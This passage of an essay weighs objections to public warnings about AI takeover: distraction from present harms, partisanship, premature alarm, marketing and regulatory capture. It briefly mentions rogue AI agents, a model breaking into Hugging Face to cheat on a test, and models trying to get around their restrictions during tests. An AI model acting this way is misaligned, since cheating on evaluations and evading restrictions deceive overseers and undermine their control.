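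The argument resurfaced in January 2024 in the *Scientific American* article "AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks". Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, regretted answering AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers because he thought people were using vague talk of extinction as a "smokescreen" for more urgent problems. Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replied that the different concerns "all add together as an emphasis to be careful".

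If van Erven is right, reading about extinction should make people less worried about problems such as bias. Grace's argument implies that this worry should stay the same or increase. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three experiments with 10,800 people. They preregistered their hypotheses before collecting any data. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

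Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening lines, about existential threats from AI. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that only the content would differ. They describe the existential risk story as one in which AI systems could escape human control, with catastrophic results. That is close to takeover, but they didn't test takeover separately from other catastrophes.

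In the first study, participants rated how likely AI was to cause various problems or be capable of causing them. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question combined two judgements, so they later asked separately how likely each problem was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the average ratings.

| What people rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
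|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The existential headlines clearly made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. If anything, they also made AI seem more capable of causing immediate harms, as Grace would expect, though only the result from Study 1 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

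Only the drop of 0.42 points in Study 2 favours the critics, and it is borderline. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing dozens of hypotheses, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The larger Study 3 found a small rise. A rough calculation from its published figures suggests that the true effect there was between a drop of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4. The experiments therefore make a large distraction effect unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

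Participants also continued to rate immediate harms as more likely than existential risks, whichever headlines they had read. Gilardi said in the University of Zurich's news article *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

But participants were only rating the risks, so they could give every one a high score, whereas a parliamentary committee with time for two hearings has to leave some risks out. Participants also read just a few headlines, once, and answered soon afterwards.

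### Money, staff and laws

Many critics worry more about how warnings affect institutions than about how they affect individual readers, because institutions have limited budgets and time. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, for example, a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks, terrorist content and child abuse material.

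The most developed version of this argument comes from AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates how automated systems affect people's rights. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say that they take long-term risks seriously but that superintelligence gets far too large a share of money, staff and political access. They point out that Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. They also found that in August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI were advertising fewer research jobs on AI's effects on society than on more speculative dangers. A fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy.

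These facts show that people worried about existential risk have money and influence, but not what would have happened without that money and influence. A donor who gives to alignment research out of fear of extinction might otherwise have given to pandemic prevention rather than to research on biased software. The fellowship gave its funder a route into the Senate, but Loi and colleagues don't name a present harm that Heinrich neglected as a result.

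Loi and colleagues also object to a method used by some people who prioritise existential risk, which multiplies the chance of extinction by the value of all the generations that might otherwise live. With trillions of future lives in the sum, even a 1% chance outweighs any harm to people alive today, so bias or wage theft can never come first. Loi and colleagues conclude that cooperation between the two camps is impossible while this method dominates. The objection is fair, but someone can fear takeover without using the method. A 50-year-old who thinks there is a 10% chance of takeover in her lifetime has reason to worry for her own sake and her children's.

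In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the distraction argument as two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. The second is that these effects distract from the harm AI does now.

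Swoboda and colleagues find little support for either premise. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than warnings. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries too, and tobacco and energy companies usually did so by playing risks down. In 2024, California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues also cite evidence that funding for AI ethics organisations continued while existential risk was getting more attention.

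The paper concedes that there may be some trade-offs. A regulator worried about bias might make companies clean up their training data, which would probably do little to prevent extinction, and a regulator worried about extinction might not require this. One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. The continued funding for AI ethics doesn't rule out distraction, because funding might have grown faster without the warnings.

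Still, takeover is unlikely to have crowded out other subjects in government. The G7's digital ministers left loss of control out of their 2026 declaration, and few submissions to the UN dialogue raised it. Distraction is more plausible in philanthropy and AI companies' research teams, where concern about existential risk has more influence. To measure it there, researchers would need to follow funders and teams over several years and see what they cut when they started spending on takeover risk.

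### Could takeover become a partisan issue?

Most voters have no settled views on AI policy. If one party's leaders take up the subject and the other party's leaders attack it, voters learn their own party's position, and many adopt it. Politicians who agree with the other party then risk looking disloyal, and supporters dismiss even good evidence because of who presents it.

Climate change is the example of a partisan issue that AI campaigners in the United States most fear repeating. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the fossil fuel lobby spent decades encouraging the suspicion that climate policy had a hidden purpose. Republicans who might have been persuaded came to see it as "a package deal" with other causes they disliked. The post calls bipartisanship "an unstable equilibrium" that opponents will try to upset. It recommends finding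 champions in both parties and giving each side its own reasons to care.

If that account is right, the indirect approach may carry more partisan risk than the direct one. A speaker who brings up takeover alongside billionaires, unions and data centres gives a conservative several reasons to object before getting to the main point. Takeover alone isn't clearly associated with either party. But a commenter on *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* thinks that keeping away from the left has also done damage. In this commenter's view, safety-minded people joined the leading AI companies and helped them race, and would have been warier of commercial motives if they had belonged to the left.

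A gap has opened between liberals and conservatives in YouGov's polls because liberals became more worried, while conservatives' concern barely changed. If the warnings had caused a backlash among conservatives, we would expect their concern to have fallen.

Stable poll numbers could still hide a partisan effect. Conservatives lived through the same rogue-agent incidents as liberals, and perhaps their concern would also have risen if President Trump hadn't played the danger down. We can't tell from the polls, but we could test this with a survey experiment that attributes the same warning about takeover to a Democratic senator, a Republican senator or a scientist. If conservatives believed the warning from the Republican but rejected it from the Democrat, the issue would already be partisan in the way that matters to campaigners.

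Politicians' positions have been less stable than the climate comparison suggests. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. By spring 2026 the same administration was discussing a government review of powerful models before their release, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes. (Its author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) The administration changed its position mainly because the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed national security officials. Opposition to safety measures can therefore weaken quickly, but in this case because of a new capability rather than a better-worded message. The change was also limited, as Trump opposed a slowdown that September.

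Democrats who want a strong regulator in principle may also turn against one that Trump controls. Platformer reports that critics fear the administration would use any licensing system to block models it considered "woke" or to extract favours from companies.

A partisan campaign can still succeed. A party with a majority can pass laws, and many major reforms began with one party. But the other party can undo those reforms later. Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on safety testing on the first day of his second term. Reversals like this are a bigger problem for preventing AI takeover than for many other causes. A limit on training powerful systems protects people only while it lasts, and other countries would have little reason to join an agreement that the next American president might abandon.

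### What if the warnings seem premature?

In 2023, some people who took existential risk seriously worried that the extinction warnings might have been too successful too soon. Politicians had put their reputations behind the warnings, but dangerous AI might still be decades away. In that case, over the next five years or so, the public would see useful products and some ordinary harms, but no catastrophe. By 2028 the warnings would look silly, and people would remember this when the real danger approached.

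Others replied at the time that AI would keep doing impressive things, so nobody would think the subject had gone away. The counterargument was that an impressive technology that seems harmless makes people stop listening to warnings.

Something like the predicted backlash came after only two years. GPT-5 disappointed many people when OpenAI released it in August 2025. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reports that Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that "Doomer narratives were wrong", though he added that things could change. Another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent human-level AI a harmful distraction that was "now effectively proven wrong". *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress* quotes his remark and disputes it. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* predicted that policymakers would now see preparing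 for much more powerful AI as less urgent.

That mood lasted less than a year, until Mythos and the rogue agents of summer 2026 made the dismissals look premature. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts, including his own, with the previous 18 months of progress. He found that nearly everyone had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, while the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. One example of the underestimates is a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-found solution to one in September 2026.

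Events have therefore supported the prediction that AI would advance quickly more than the separate claim that AI will take over. A model that proves theorems, or even one that breaks into Hugging Face to cheat on a test, is consistent with a future in which people stay in charge.

An accurate warning can also look wrong for a long time. Suppose the chance of a takeover were 5% every year, which would be an appalling risk. The chance of getting through five years without one would still be

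0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77.

Even if a campaigner estimated the risk correctly, five years would probably pass without a takeover, and critics would call the warning a false alarm. They would say the same if precautions had prevented a takeover. An actual takeover would restore the campaigner's credibility too late for anyone to act on the warning.

Campaigners can protect themselves partly by making smaller predictions that people can check. Someone who said in 2024 that models would try to get around their restrictions during tests could point to real examples two years later. Campaigners can also be careful with dates, which are handled carelessly in much of the current publicity. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that some experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. In September, Amodei warned that AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months.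 He was giving an earliest date, not a forecast, but if nothing has happened by April 2027, opponents will probably quote the six months without the qualification.

The people who urged caution in 2023 recommended saying openly that nobody knows when dangerous AI will arrive, and that governments should prepare now because it could be soon. This is less dramatic than predicting a date, but it would still be true if a year passed without a catastrophe. They also recommended staying on good terms with people who work on AI's present harms, who would look right if a catastrophe was slow to come.

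### Do the warnings advertise AI?

A company that says its product could overthrow humanity is also saying the product is extremely powerful. About a quarter of Americans think AI leaders' warnings are marketing. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* similarly argues that the existential risk framing leads investors to put more capital into the digital economy.

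Some people in the industry have the opposite complaint. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker criticised Amodei for turning the public against AI (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). Baker thought this hostility was encouraging opposition to data centres and making business difficult for AI companies, and he asked Amodei to present a more positive image. Amodei answered that the public's view came mainly from "a crisis of trust", and that companies would have to win people back by delivering benefits such as cures for diseases.

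Both complaints could be true, because the audiences differ. A pension fund that hears AI is about to become enormously powerful may buy shares, while a voter who hears the same speech may sign a petition against a data centre. The evidence on the public favours Baker, since Hou and colleagues found that people who read about AI's dangers became less positive about its effect on society. There is no comparable experiment on investors or business customers, though one would be easy to run.

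Companies' actions are better evidence of their sincerity than their statements. In September 2026 the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace of development "even at a cost", in Berkowitz's words. Kahn reports that OpenAI had already paused parts of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. These delays cost money, but they were short, and both companies went on to build more powerful systems.

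Many people who give the same warning have no AI product to sell. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, an essay on how to be sceptical about AI responsibly, Williams (2026) points out that AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records take imminent superintelligence seriously. He concludes that dismissing the idea as the talk of charlatans would be wrong.

But a sincere warning can still make the problem worse. An ambitious reader who is warned that AI could give somebody decisive power over the world may decide to be the one who builds it. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, for example, helped to inspire the founding of OpenAI. Such warnings have probably done more to speed up AI than any marketing effect. However, they came in books for specialists, and by 2026 few people with the money to build such a system could have been unaware of its potential.

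### Do they help big companies shut out rivals?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets rules that serve its interests at the public's expense. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He repeated the charge after Amodei published his legislative proposals in November 2026. He wrote that requirements such as risk assessments and audits "are fixed costs that big labs can absorb".

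A fixed compliance cost does burden small companies more than large ones. Suppose that complying with a new law costs every AI developer $20 million a year. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in August 2026, so it would pay about 0.03% of its revenue. A start-up with revenue of $40 million would pay half. The start-up might close or sell itself to a larger company, even if nobody intended the law to have that effect.

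Legislators can avoid this by setting a threshold. If the law applied only to developers that spend more than, say, $1 billion a year on training, the start-up would pay nothing. Amodei told his critics that many of the rules Anthropic has backed contain such exemptions, based on revenue, training costs or how advanced a model is. His colleague Jack Clark had made the same argument about California's SB 53. Anthropic was the only major AI company to publicly support that law before it passed, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture*.

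Sacks also objects to having any regulator. He says that a "DMV for AI", named after the American offices where drivers wait for their licences, would leave models waiting to be tested and hold America back against China. Kahn replies that San Francisco regulates its restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them. Large chains probably find the rules easier to follow, but diners are better off with food safety laws. He adds that some of China's AI rules, such as those on labelling AI-generated content, are already stricter than America's. The restaurant comparison is limited because training a leading AI model costs far more than opening a restaurant, so few companies compete to begin with.

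Some people who support regulation also worry about regulatory capture. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. A campaigner can agree with Noah and still think takeover is a serious danger, because a company's reasons for wanting a law don't affect how likely AI is to escape human control.

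Some measures against takeover would hurt the leading companies most. A cap on how powerful AI systems may become would hold the leaders at that limit and give slower rivals time to catch up. Licences that require years of paperwork would instead protect the leaders from those rivals. A legislator who suspects that a bill was shaped to benefit the companies it regulates can therefore ask who would have to change their plans if it passed, and who would be exempt.

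Exempting small developers also has a drawback. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long warned about smaller models that anyone can download and modify. This matters most for misuse, since a small model might be enough to help someone make a weapon. A takeover would probably need a system near the frontier, so for some years a law could exempt small companies and still cover most of the danger. But developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power. A threshold that covers every dangerous system in 2027 could miss some by 2030, and if legislators lowered it to cover them, more small companies would face the costs that Sacks describes.
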